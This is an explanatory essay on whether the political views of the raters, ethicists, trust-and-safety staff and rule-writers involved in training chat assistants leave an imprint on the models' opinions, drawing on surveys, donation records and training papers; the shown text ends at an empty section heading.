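# The politics of expert and rater pools and their effect on the opinions of language models

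## How can the people who judge a model's answers leave their opinions in it?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting which words come next, based on the words so far. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude start out as language models. Their developers then train them further with written rules, example answers and many thousands of judgments about which of two answers is better. Many of those judgments concern accuracy, tone or safety, but some touch on issues that divide voters, so researchers have asked whether the political views of the people who make the judgments show up in the assistant's answers.

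The *panel* is the whole set of people whose judgments developers use for this. It can include ethicists and other outside experts, a company's own policy and trust-and-safety staff (who decide what a service will allow), and *raters*, the people a company pays to score or compare answers. Papers also call raters annotators, labellers or crowdworkers. A model has a *political lean* if it tends, on some measure, to give answers typical of one political side. A lean is different from an error, because a question of values may have no correct answer.

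### From text predictor to assistant

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail how OpenAI turned its text predictor GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Later training methods are mostly variations on the same steps. It helps to follow one contested question through these steps, such as an American user's "Should the government make it harder to buy a gun?"

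The developer first runs a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, through a program that adjusts itself until it predicts the text well. The result is a *base model*, which isn't yet an assistant. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it continued with a mock-Zen dialogue about the flavour of smelly feet. A base model might likewise continue the gun question as a gun owners' forum, a newspaper editorial or an exam paper, depending on what the surrounding words resemble. Before raters are involved, the choices that shape the model are made by the millions of people who wrote the text and the engineers who decided which text to collect and which to filter out.

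Everything after that is *post-training*, which starts with example answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data firm Scale AI, and trained GPT-3 to imitate their answers to about 13,000 prompts. A contractor given the gun question could argue for restrictions, argue against them, or present both cases. Even a contractor who presented both had to choose which came first. The contractors had less say over which questions came up. Most prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and for most of the project OpenAI chose those customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees.

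Next the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking can be split into pairs of a better and a worse answer, and these records are called *preference data*. Suppose two answers to the gun question are equally long, polite and accurate, but one opens with the number of gun deaths and the other with the constitutional right to bear arms. The contractor has to put one of them first. That choice may not feel political to the contractor, which is partly why such choices are hard to screen out.

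Contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, and OpenAI collected only one judgment for most of them to save money. So when two contractors would have disagreed, the outcome depended on which one got the task. Much of that disagreement presumably had nothing to do with politics.

Developers then use the preference data to train a *reward model*, a second model that learns to give each answer a score matching the raters' choices. The raters are no longer needed after this, because the reward model also scores answers to questions that no rater saw. If raters tended to prefer answers that opened with gun deaths, the reward model may favour similar openings in answers about waiting periods or magazine limits.

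Researchers can look for opinions directly in the scores that reward models give. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven openly available reward models score every answer option on questions from American opinion surveys, then converted the scores into shares to compare with those of real respondents. The reward models consistently matched some groups better than others, and on these questions the best match was with people from the American South with less formal education. The scores therefore aren't neutral, but this result doesn't show that raters put the opinions there. A reward model is usually built from a language model (OpenAI used one it had just trained on example answers), so it can carry over opinions from the language model's training text.

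The last step trains the assistant toward the kinds of answers raters preferred. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts for this, without further human labels. A popular alternative, *direct preference optimization* or DPO, skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the preference data. Depending on the training formula, the assistant may open with gun deaths more consistently than the raters chose answers that did. A model that has been through all these steps is called an *instruction-tuned model*.

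### Rule-writers, answer-writers and comparers

These steps involve three jobs: writing the *rulebook* (the instructions or principles that define a good answer), writing example answers, and comparing answers. For InstructGPT, the same contractors wrote the example answers and compared answers, while OpenAI's researchers wrote the rulebook and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. The researchers also chose the contractors, partly by how often their labels on a test task matched the researchers' own. Ouyang and colleagues therefore named themselves, and by proxy OpenAI, among those whose preferences had shaped the model.

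Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed possible outcomes. Ouyang and colleagues suspected, but didn't test, that this habit came partly from their own instructions, which told contractors to reward epistemic humility. The contractors may have favoured hedged answers, and the reward model may then have learned the pattern. If they're right, the same instruction would push contractors of either party towards an answer to the gun question that lists both sides, so a rulebook can suppress raters' opinions as well as pass on those of the people who wrote it.

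It may not have mattered very much which 40 people OpenAI hired. A separate group of raters, who contributed no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original contractors. Reward models also predicted the choices of raters outside their training group 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for raters inside it. These results are evidence against a large influence from raters' personal quirks. They provide little evidence about a slant that the whole pool might share, because the second group came from the same two vendors.

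### When a model does the rating

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, and developers can now have a model do much of the work. The developer writes principles, a model uses them to choose between two answers, and its choice goes into the preference data in place of a rater's. Anthropic has trained Claude with one such method, Constitutional AI, since 2023. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude itself uses the constitution to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses.

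Anthropic still uses human raters. In its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), the company describes post-training that aims at the values in the constitution, and reports engaging workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Its account of the training doesn't give the share of comparisons made by humans rather than machines, so an outsider can't tell how much the raters' judgments still count.

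To the extent that a model replaces human raters, influence moves to the judging model and the people who write its principles. Few people write them. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which the company calls the "final authority" on its vision for Claude, credits Amanda Askell with most of the text and Joe Carlsmith with significant parts, and lists three other main contributors. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy also helped. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that dozens of people have contributed text to that company's rulebook, anyone at OpenAI can propose changes, and a group from several departments approves the result. OpenAI has also run pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules. Their comments led to some changes,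 though the company concedes that these studies don't yet reflect broad perspectives.

One advantage of the shift is that anyone can read a published rulebook and object to a sentence in it, which nobody can do with 33,000 rankings. But Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* that principles fixed in advance bypass human disagreement and risk enforcing a narrow set of values. OpenAI argues that somebody has to make these choices, because intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs between values a model should accept. Anthropic acknowledges that its aims for Claude's ethics are "not fully neutral" between ethical and philosophical positions.

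Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reproduces some of the written traits that the company has trained its models towards since early 2024, by rewarding answers that come closer to them. One trait names gun control measures, abortion rights and immigration as topics on which Claude should offer information or different perspectives without taking a side. Whether a rater favours gun control therefore matters much less, because staff have already decided that the assistant shouldn't answer yes or no. The trait leaves open how to write the balanced answer, such as which arguments deserve space and which statistics come first. When a model judges the answers, it makes those decisions, and it may apply whatever lean it got from its own training text, raters and earlier rules.

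Agreement between judging models doesn't remove this worry, because two models with the same lean would also agree. When Anthropic tested several assistants for even-handedness, it used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader instead of people. This was a test, not a training run. Claude's verdicts matched those of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 92% of cases, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed in only 85%.

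A rulebook also doesn't fully determine what a model does. OpenAI measured how well its models complied with its own Model Spec, and the results ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Where a model departs from the rules, other parts of its training can shape what it does.

### What a claim of political imprint has to establish

Putting a model's lean down to its panel takes three separate findings:

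1. The panel differs politically from the public.
2. That difference changes the panel's judgments.
3. Those judgments change the model.

A panel's political makeup doesn't show that its judgments differ by party, or that those judgments changed the model. An American panel might consist almost entirely of Democrats but compare only summaries or computer code, where party makes no difference. Or raters might split by party over answers about guns but make too few of these comparisons to move the model. This second possibility may apply to InstructGPT. OpenAI's contractors ticked one box when an answer expressed an opinion and another when it expressed a moral judgment, but such answers were too rare to show significant differences between the models. Any political effect on InstructGPT would have had to spread from a small number of cases, or from judgments about other things.

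It's also risky to infer the raters' influence from the finished model's opinions. Several studies have found that some models' survey answers resemble those of liberal, educated Americans, but web text or a rulebook alone could produce that resemblance. The better test is to look for a *panel effect*, the difference between two models trained alike except for who was on the panel.

In a study by Ali and colleagues, whether raters' politics affected their judgments depended on what they were judging. The researchers asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Conservatives found the answers more sensitive and more emotionally aware than liberals did, but politics made no significant difference to ratings of toxicity, helpfulness or stereotyping. Ali and colleagues then trained separate models on the two groups' ratings, and those models differed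 too. The study doesn't show who rates answers for commercial laboratories, because the researchers picked their own raters and aimed for political balance.

### What "liberal" and "conservative" measure

Most evidence on the politics of panels comes from the United States and rests on *self-placement*. A survey asks people whether they consider themselves liberal, moderate or conservative, often with gradations such as "very liberal", and researchers compare the panel's shares with the national ones. Among Americans, the label people choose matches their party and policy views fairly closely, but it doesn't show what they think about every issue. Many Americans who call themselves conservative support background checks for gun buyers, for example. "Moderate" is even less precise, because it includes people with middling opinions, people whose strong opinions don't line up with either party,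 and people who pay little attention to politics. A panel with twice the national share of liberals therefore isn't necessarily twice as supportive of restricting gun sales, and researchers interested in that issue would learn more by asking about it directly.

The labels also mean different things in different countries. In the United States, a liberal is someone on the left, who typically wants more government spending on social programmes and tighter gun laws. In Germany, the word brings to mind the Free Democrats, a pro-business party that wants lower taxes. In Australia, the Liberal Party is the main party of the centre-right. The meaning of "conservative" also varies, because countries have different things to conserve, so a German conservative can be content with strict gun laws and compulsory health insurance. European surveys more often ask people to place themselves on a scale from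 left to right, which is easier to compare across countries, though not perfectly.

The word "liberal" can mean different things in different countries, which matters for any study that pools them. Ali and colleagues compared liberals with conservatives across two countries, including Germany. Their statistical model includes a term for country, which corrects for Germans giving higher or lower ratings overall but not for a German who chose "liberal" to mean support for low taxes.

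## What are the politics of academic ethicists and trust-and-safety staff?

Ethicists and trust-and-safety staff help shape the rules for a model's behavior by advising on them, writing parts of them or deciding which requests a model should refuse. They rarely compare a model's answers themselves. AI companies generally don't publish information about the politics of either group. There are good surveys of the academic fields that many ethicists come from, but the evidence on trust-and-safety staff is much thinner, and most of what people cite is about other groups.

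### Philosophers

In *Ideological diversity, hostility, and discrimination in philosophy*, Peters, Honeycutt and colleagues (2020) asked philosophers to place themselves on a seven-point scale from very left-leaning to very right-leaning. They avoided the labels "liberal" and "conservative" because the survey was international. They recruited participants in June and July 2018 through PHILOS-L, an international email list that then had 11,388 subscribers. They excluded 275 people under rules set in advance, which left 794. Of these, two-thirds lived in Europe and 22% in North America, and 38% were graduate students.

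Of the 794 respondents, 75% leaned left, 11% were moderate and 14% leaned right. One in five chose "very left-leaning" and 13 people chose "very right-leaning". Slightly more leaned left on social and ethical issues (78%) than on economic ones (73%).

Of the 280 participants who named ethics as a specialism, 217 leaned left, 24 were moderate and 39 leaned right, a split similar to that among the other participants. A company that wanted a conservative ethicist could therefore find one, but would probably have to search deliberately. Philosophers of religion were the most evenly divided group, with 28 on the left and 25 on the right.

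The obvious weakness is that only about 7% of the list's subscribers ended up in the sample, and a survey about political bias may attract people with strong feelings about it, on either side. Peters and colleagues point out that their participants resemble those in earlier surveys of the field, but those surveys could have had the same flaw. Voter records are better evidence here because they don't depend on who chooses to answer a questionnaire. Peters and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel looked up 375 philosophers in the public records of several US states and found that 87% were Democrats and 8% were Republicans. Those figures are old and cover only the US, but non-response can't explain them. Graduate students don't account for the result in the 2018 survey either, since 73% of full professors leaned left, compared with 75% of graduate students.

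Peters and colleagues also asked how often participants would hold a political perspective against a colleague. The table gives the share on each side who answered "occasionally" or more often.

| Decision | Left-leaning participants, against the right | Right-leaning participants, against the left |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a paper | 32% | 20% |
| Reviewing a grant application | 42% | 23% |
| Inviting a symposium speaker | 38% | 12% |
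| Choosing between two equally qualified job candidates | 56% | 46% |

These answers are about imagined decisions, and participants may have pictured different people when they read "right-leaning". One wrote that they wouldn't invite a far-right speaker to a conference, but that this had no bearing on how they would treat someone from the centre right. About half the participants said that discrimination in either direction was "not at all justified". Still, because there are five times as many people on the left as on the right, a conservative philosopher is far more likely than a left-leaning one to face a reviewer from the other side. It isn't surprising that people further to the right reported more hostility (the correlation was 0.47, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Some hostility also came from within the left. Marxists and anarchists complained about liberals,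 and some moderate left-wingers said they kept quiet around more radical colleagues.

This matters to an AI company mostly when it recruits advisers. If it asks well-known philosophers to recommend other philosophers, the recommendations will reflect their preferences. The company may also hear fewer conservative arguments than its number of conservative advisers would suggest. Participants in general said they would be more reluctant to defend an argument of their own if it led to a right-leaning conclusion (2.6 on a five-point scale) than to a left-leaning one (1.9).

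### Bioethicists

There is stronger evidence on American bioethicists, who study ethical questions in medicine, biology and public health. *Bioethicists Today* (Pierson, Gibert and colleagues, 2024) reported the results of the Views in Bioethics Survey. According to Pierson's online summary, *Survey: bioethicists' views on bioethical issues*, the researchers tried to contact everyone who had presented at the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities conference in 2021 or 2022, or who was affiliated with a US bioethics training programme. Of the 1,713 people contacted, 824 (48%) completed the survey.

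The respondents were even more one-sided than the philosophers. The table combines survey figures that Kusterbeck reported for the medical publisher Relias Media with passages from the paper quoted in *How liberal are American bioethicists?*, an article on the bioethics news site BioEdge.

| | Bioethicists in the survey | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 87% | 25% |
| Moderate | 9% | 37% |
| Conservative | 4.5% | 36% |
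| White | about 80% | 64% |
| Protestant | 15% | 47% |
| Catholic | 14% | 21% |
| Jewish | 14% | 2.5% |
| Atheist | 18% | 3% |
| Agnostic | 13% | 4% |

Just under half of the bioethicists belonged to an organised religion, compared with more than three-quarters of Americans. Among the bioethicists, 62% had at least one parent with an advanced degree, such as a master's or a doctorate, while only 14% of Americans hold such a degree themselves. The two education figures aren't directly comparable, because one describes parents and the other describes the whole population, but the gap is too big for that to explain it all.

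The 87% includes people who chose "slightly liberal". If the national survey didn't offer that option, some people with the same views would have called themselves moderate, and the table would exaggerate the difference somewhat. This difference in options could hardly account for most of the gap between 87% and 25%.

Non-response is less of a problem here than it was for the philosophers. Even if none of the 889 people who failed to reply were liberal, liberals would make up 42% of everybody contacted, which is still well above the national share. But there is some doubt about the numbers. Schonfeld (2024), *ASBH and the VIBeS Survey*, an editorial by the president of the bioethics society whose conference supplied many of the names, puts the number of respondents behind the paper's analysis at 515. If the 87% came from only those people, the same assumption would lower the liberal share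 to 26%, about the same as the public's. That assumption is too extreme to believe, but the calculation shows how much the conclusion depends on the people who didn't answer.

Schonfeld mainly objects to who was surveyed. The survey favoured academics and required respondents to spend at least 20% of their time on bioethics. By one estimate, as many as 32,000 people do ethics work in US hospitals, often alongside another job, and most of them could not have been sampled. Schonfeld thinks their views may be closer to the public's, but concedes that they may not be. The survey is therefore good evidence about people who teach bioethics and speak at its main conference, but weak evidence about the wider group who help hospitals decide when to withdraw treatment.

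### How far the liberal label predicts their answers

Knowing that a bioethicist is liberal helps predict their advice to a company on some questions more than others. It is a good guide on abortion, which 87% of the bioethicists considered ethically permissible, according to Pierson's summary. The American public is less supportive, though BioEdge notes that more than half support abortion to some degree.

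Among the bioethicists, 59% thought it permissible for clinicians to help patients end their own lives at the patients' request, about the same as the level of public support. Only 15% thought it permissible to offer payment for organs such as kidneys, and Pierson and colleagues concluded that the public is more open to the idea. The size of that gap is uncertain. *At the Table or On the Menu*, a commentary from the Christian Medical & Dental Associations, warns that differences in method rule out a direct comparison with the public on this question.

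Kusterbeck reports that bioethicists tended to give equal weight to saving lives regardless of age, while the public tends to put younger patients first. If a user asked an assistant which of two patients should get the last ventilator, advice from bioethicists could move the answer away from what most Americans think, in a direction that has little to do with party.

The bioethicists also disagreed with each other. They were divided on paying blood donors, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. *Bioethicists' Perspectives on Ethical Research*, another paper from the same survey, describes disagreement over whether a study in a poor country may offer participants the local standard of care instead of the best available, and over whether to restrict pregnant adults from taking part in research. It also describes broad opposition to publishing instructions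 for making viruses that could cause a pandemic. AI developers face this last question directly when they decide what a model should refuse, and a more politically balanced group might well give the same answer.

*Comparing the results of two surveys on the views of bioethicists* (Räsänen, Nissinen and Louhiala, 2024) reports a separate survey of people who had published in nine bioethics journals in 2021, along with journal editors and board members. It received 200 replies, probably including many from outside the United States. Respondents leaned the same way on several issues that divide American parties: 78% agreed that medically induced abortion is permissible, 83% thought the United States should adopt universal healthcare, and 86% rejected the death penalty.

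Questions about transgender people split the same 200 respondents. On whether doctors should be allowed to give puberty blockers to children with gender dysphoria, 35% agreed, 34% disagreed and the rest couldn't say or didn't know enough. On whether trans women should be allowed to compete in women's sports, 28% agreed and 44% disagreed. Someone who knew only that bioethicists are overwhelmingly liberal would probably have guessed both results wrong. If a company let such a group settle its model's answers, the model could take a recognisably liberal position on abortion but no clear position on women's sports.

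On some of these questions, religion predicted ethicists' views better than whether they called themselves liberal. In the survey by Räsänen and colleagues, 61% of theists disagreed that abortion is permissible, compared with 10% of atheists. For voluntary euthanasia, the figures were 75% and 4%. A company that wants balance on questions of life and death may therefore benefit more from recruiting some religious ethicists than from tracking how many of its ethicists are Republicans.

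### Different moral theories, similar politics

Companies could instead look for variety in moral theory, since philosophers hold many different views on it. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. One question was about the three main families of ethical theory. Deontology judges actions by duties and rules, consequentialism judges them by their results, and virtue ethics starts from what a person of good character would do.

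No single ethical theory has majority support among philosophers. In the PhilPapers survey, 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32% deontology and 31% consequentialism, and respondents could choose more than one. A third gave some other answer, such as rejecting all three. The theories can conflict even in simple cases. In one thought experiment, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Of the philosophers surveyed, 63% said to divert it. When the only way to save the five was to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path, 22% said to push, although the number of deaths is the same.

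The same philosophers agree much more about politics than about ethical theory. 53% favoured socialism and 30% capitalism. In political philosophy, 44% leaned towards egalitarianism, which gives priority to equality, and only 13% towards libertarianism, which gives priority to individual liberty and usually to free markets. 82% considered abortion in the first trimester permissible, and 75% considered capital punishment impermissible. Since no ethical theory has more than 37% support, the 75% majority against capital punishment must include supporters of several theories.

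A company could therefore appoint a deontologist, a consequentialist and a virtue ethicist, accurately describe the panel as philosophically diverse, and still have three people who vote the same way. They might disagree about whether a model should ever lie to prevent harm, but they would probably agree about the death penalty.

### The ethicists whom AI companies consult

No survey covers this group, but there are reasons to expect it to resemble the academic samples to some extent. Companies presumably find outside advisers through publications, conference talks and personal contacts, which favour the academics who were sent the questionnaires. Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, who wrote much of Claude's constitution, both trained as philosophers, but a field's average politics is not a reliable guide to any individual's.

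There are also reasons to expect ethicists who work for or advise AI companies to differ politically from their academic colleagues. Colleagues who distrust technology and business may have turned down the same offers. Socialism was well ahead of capitalism in the PhilPapers survey, but people who chose to work for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars are unlikely to have exactly the same split.

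Another likely difference comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their time and money. In Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* (2026), an AI news site describes the movement as prominent in the San Francisco Bay Area and notes that many of its members have gone into building and researching AI. Pierson posted the summary of the bioethics survey on a forum for effective altruists, and observed there that many of them don't hold bioethicists in high regard. Several replies bore this out. One called it "genuinely insane" to treat preventing a death as equally important at any age, and another thought it contradictory to accept abortion but reject choosing embryos for non-medical traits. (Only 22% of the bioethicists had accepted that kind of embryo selection.)

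An ethicist inside an AI company could share the politics of academic bioethicists and still disagree with them about kidney sales and saving the young first. Based on the surveys, it is reasonable to guess that a company's ethicists lean left unless the company has tried to recruit otherwise. Outsiders can't tell from these surveys how far they lean or on which issues.

### Trust-and-safety staff

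Trust-and-safety teams deal with fraud, harassment, child abuse material and other misuse of an online service. Most research on them is about social media and other platforms, where they have worked for decades, so it is only indirect evidence about people who do similar jobs for chatbots.

No published survey appears to have asked trust-and-safety staff about their politics. The *2026 Global Compensation Survey for T&S Professionals*, run by the Trust and Safety Professional Association (TSPA), is about pay. A political survey would be difficult to run. Pierson and colleagues could start from conference programmes and lists of faculty, but trust-and-safety work requires no licence or particular degree, and TSPA has no individual members for a researcher to contact. Staff also have reasons to be wary. One manager told researchers that they and most of their team worked under aliases because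 of the risk of threats and harassment.

Shulruff and Menking (2026) interviewed that manager and 46 other people between June 2023 and July 2024 for *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*. Of the 47 interviewees, 64% were women, 74% lived in North America and 73% had at least ten years' experience. They included 18 directors and 12 managers. The researchers recruited at industry events and through snowball sampling, in which interviewees suggested others. This helps reach people who would ignore a stranger's email, but it also tends to produce a sample of people who know and like each other. Shulruff and Menking do not report the interviewees' politics.

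The other details about the interviewees don't fill that gap. American women vote Democratic somewhat more often than men do, but the difference is too small to support a conclusion about a sample of 47. Some interviewees had worked for charities or studied social work, which might also suggest Democratic leanings, but other evidence points the other way. Skeadas, Louie and Roberts (2026), in *Examining Moral Injury in the Trust and Safety Profession*, write that veterans and people from military intelligence have "a major presence" on these teams, though they give no figure. Only two of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees mentioned a background in law enforcement or national security, but the interviewers didn't ask everyone about earlier careers, so there may have been more.

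When describing their work, the interviewees most often said they wanted to protect users, and many took pride in being able to see both sides of a dispute. One said they had never met a colleague who was there "to censor for the wrong motives". There is no reason to doubt their sincerity, but these motives don't show what their politics are. A liberal and a conservative can both want to protect users and still disagree about whether a post on gender identity harms anyone. Several of the hard cases in the interviews left room for this kind of disagreement, such as how to enforce a rule against slurs when some of the people using a slur belong to the group it insults.

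Shulruff and Menking cite a 2023 study by Denyer Willis, based partly on 64 interviews, which concluded that trust-and-safety staff mainly protect their companies. If that's right, their personal politics may matter less than what their employer thinks will satisfy regulators, advertisers and customers, and the employer's view can change after an election even if the staff's views don't.

### What donation records can show

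Without a survey, commentators often turn to political donations. The Federal Election Commission publishes the names and employers of people who give to US federal campaigns, and donations from technology company employees lean heavily Democratic. In *Big Tech Moves (Slightly) to the Right*, Pardes and Burke found that the Republican share of donations from employees of Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta had risen to 15% in an earlier midterm cycle.

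Employees of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI gave $2.02 million to Democrats and $274,000 to Republicans between April and June 2026, according to *OpenAI Employees Dropped More Than $296K on Democrats While Republicans Got Nothing*, an article in the conservative outlet The Western Journal. The split between the parties varied by company, and some money went to neither party.

| Employees of | Total given | To Democrats | To Republicans |
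|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about $1,616,000 | 69% | 13% |
| Google | about $608,000 | 72% | 2% |
| OpenAI | about $296,000 | 100% | 0% |
| Meta | about $245,000 | 65% | 22% |
| xAI | $1,641 | 63% | 37% |

For several reasons, this table doesn't show the politics of the people who write the rules for AI models.

The donation records cover whole companies, so a donation from Google could come from somebody who sells advertising or designs phones. The Western Journal notes that it couldn't separate out the AI divisions at Google or Meta. Trust-and-safety staff are a small part of any of these companies. Even the donors who work on "AI safety" mostly do a different job. AI safety researchers study how to keep powerful models under control, while trust-and-safety staff deal with people who misuse a service.

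Most Anthropic employees don't appear in the donation data, and those who do are likely to be richer and more interested in politics than their colleagues. Transformer counted 302 donations from Anthropic employees, worth more than $880,000, by the end of March 2026. The average was more than $12,500 per donor, which implies roughly 70 donors. Small donors are missing too, because the FEC lists people only once their donations add up to $200. The employer field also contains mistakes. Transformer found $17,500 of donations listed under OpenAI from a person who had left for Anthropic in 2024.

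Dollar totals also give more weight to people with more money. Daniel Ziegler, a researcher at Anthropic, gave $500,000 in the quarter that The Western Journal examined, or 31% of the company's total. If the article counted that donation as Democratic, as it did a similar one from an OpenAI employee, leaving it out would cut the Democratic share of Anthropic's total from 69% to about 55%. At OpenAI, a single donation of $200,000 made up two-thirds of the total. The donations from xAI add up to less than a typical Anthropic donor gave.

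Finally, a donation to a Democrat can be about a single issue. Both of those large donations went to a group supporting Alex Bores, a New York politician who had sponsored a state law on AI safety and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. People who supported Bores because of that law had to give to a Democrat, whatever they thought about taxes or guns. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported in August 2026 that 45 Anthropic employees and 16 OpenAI employees had donated to Bores directly. Anthropic's political action committee, which passes money from employees on to candidates, split its donations 55 to 45 in favour of Republicans.

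Executives can also have very different politics from their staff. Mission Local reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave a combined $50 million to a network of groups that support AI-friendly candidates and to a group that supports Donald Trump. That is more than 150 times what OpenAI's employees gave in the table above. Judged by total dollars, OpenAI would look like a Republican company, but donation size doesn't measure influence over a model's rulebook. The donation records are decent evidence that employees who donate mostly favour Democrats, but they don't show what non-donors, including policy managers, think about issues such as immigration.

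### Meta's move to Texas

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would move its trust-and-safety and content moderation teams out of California and base its US content review in Texas. He said this would help to build trust, because there would be less concern in Texas about the teams' bias.

California's technology workers live among Democrats. *Even as tech bosses swing to the right* (Riccardi, 2025) reports that Santa Clara County, which covers most of Silicon Valley, voted 68% to 28% for Kamala Harris over Donald Trump in 2024. It also reports that some technology executives had moved towards Trump, while their workforce had largely stayed liberal. But a county's vote is a rough guide to the politics of one team in one company, and moving to Texas doesn't necessarily mean moving to a conservative area, because Austin, where Meta already had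 a large office, also votes heavily Democratic.

Moving a team from California to Texas could still change its politics if liberal employees resigned and the company hired locally to replace them. Meta doesn't appear to have published figures on how many policy staff moved or left, or on how they vote. Zuckerberg announced at the same time that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on topics such as immigration and gender. If moderators later left up more posts criticising immigration, the new rules would be enough to explain it, even if the moderators' politics hadn't changed. The announcement is good evidence that Meta wanted to address a perception of bias, but it isn't evidence about whether the California staff were biased or whether the Texas staff are less so.

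### Policy staff and outsourced moderators

Arguments about the politics of "moderators" often conflate two groups with very different amounts of power. Policy staff, who usually work directly for the company, write the rules. In the *Columbia Journalism Review*, a former policy specialist at Twitter and the streaming site Twitch calls the job "a position of immense power" because trust-and-safety departments in effect govern what people can do online. Front-line moderators apply the rules to individual posts, and many work for outsourcing firms in countries such as the Philippines, India and Kenya. Shulruff and Menking summarise earlier research on these moderators' working conditions, which include low pay, quotas, accuracy targets and constant exposure to disturbing material.

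An accuracy target leaves little room for a moderator's own opinions. The company checks a sample of decisions against the answer it considers correct, so a moderator who wants to keep the job has to predict the company's answer. Shulruff and Menking's interviewees said that policy teams have to write rules broad enough to cover many cases but specific enough for a large workforce or software to apply. Policy teams make most of the contestable decisions, such as whether an insult aimed at immigrants counts as hate speech, when they write these rules.

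Moderators still have to use some judgment because rules can't anticipate everything. One interviewee warned that a set of rules is never finished because people keep finding new ways to misuse a product. When a case falls between two rules, a moderator's background can matter, but American party labels often don't describe that background well. A moderator in Manila might be a devout Catholic who opposes abortion and supports a large role for government in the economy, which in the United States would align them with Republicans on the first issue and Democrats on the second. Whatever their beliefs, moderators who have never lived in the United States may also not recognise a phrase that American voters immediately associate with one party.

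Policy staff in places like California write the instructions, and moderators in places like Manila make most of the individual decisions, so even a reliable survey of one group wouldn't describe the other. Shulruff and Menking's sample is much closer to the policy staff. More than a third of their interviewees had worked in content moderation or customer service at some point, but by the time of the interviews most were or had been managers or directors.

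## Who are the paid raters, and how do they differ from the public?

Several AI developers have surveyed their raters, and many academics have surveyed the online pools that raters come from. These surveys are good evidence that raters are younger and better educated than the public. The evidence on raters' politics is less direct, because the developers' published surveys did not cover politics. Most of it comes from academics who recruited people from the same platforms for other studies, usually in the United States.

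### OpenAI's contractors

The best-documented early panel is the group of about 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues sent them a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. Fourteen were under 35, and 17 had a university degree, including seven with a master's. Ten described themselves as Southeast Asian and six as White. The nationality percentages imply 18 answers, from four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries.

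Their politics would be hard to guess from this. A graduate in Dhaka may have firm views about religion and the state but none about American gun laws. If InstructGPT's opinions came from liberal American raters, three Americans out of 18 must have had a lot of influence. The survey can't rule that out, because it was small, about half of the contractors didn't reply, and the ones who did most of the work may not have been typical.

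*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, published two years earlier in 2020, describes a similar survey of 21 people who compared summaries for OpenAI. That group was more likely to be White and American than the later raters, so a claim about the politics of "OpenAI's raters" needs a date.

### Hiring people who agree with the researchers

OpenAI gave applicants for the InstructGPT work a screening test with four parts:

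1. Applicants flagged sensitive text, which OpenAI defined as anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, "whether by being toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental, political, etc." The researchers had flagged the same text and measured how often the applicant agreed with them.
2. Applicants ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
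3. Applicants wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
4. Applicants listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

The researchers made the final choice subjectively, but looked for about 75% agreement on each of the first two parts and a grade of 6 on the third. OpenAI couldn't legally hire people by demographic category, so it used the fourth part to try to cover a broad range of groups.

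A test like this can make the panel resemble the researchers who chose it, even if nobody asks applicants about politics. Suppose the ranking test had 100 pairs of answers, 20 of which turned on political taste. Two applicants are equally good at judging ordinary quality, and each agrees with the researchers on 60 of the other 80 pairs. The first shares the researchers' politics and agrees with them on 18 of the political pairs, scoring 78%. The second doesn't and agrees on only eight, scoring 68%. A cutoff of 75% would accept only the first. The real test probably contained far fewer political pairs, which would make the effect smaller. The flagging test may matter more, because political content was one reason to flag a text as sensitive. An applicant who didn't flag a sentence about immigration that the researchers had flagged would have lost marks.

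Some evidence suggests that the screening made little practical difference. OpenAI checked its results with separate raters who hadn't taken this test, and their overall preferences were similar to those of the screened raters. They also agreed with each other slightly more often than the screened raters (77% against 73%), though one would expect the screened raters to agree more if the test had selected an unusually like-minded group. But these are averages over all kinds of prompts, and only about 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model contained sensitive content. The screened raters could have agreed noticeably more often on those prompts without changing the average much.

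### Anthropic's early crowdworkers

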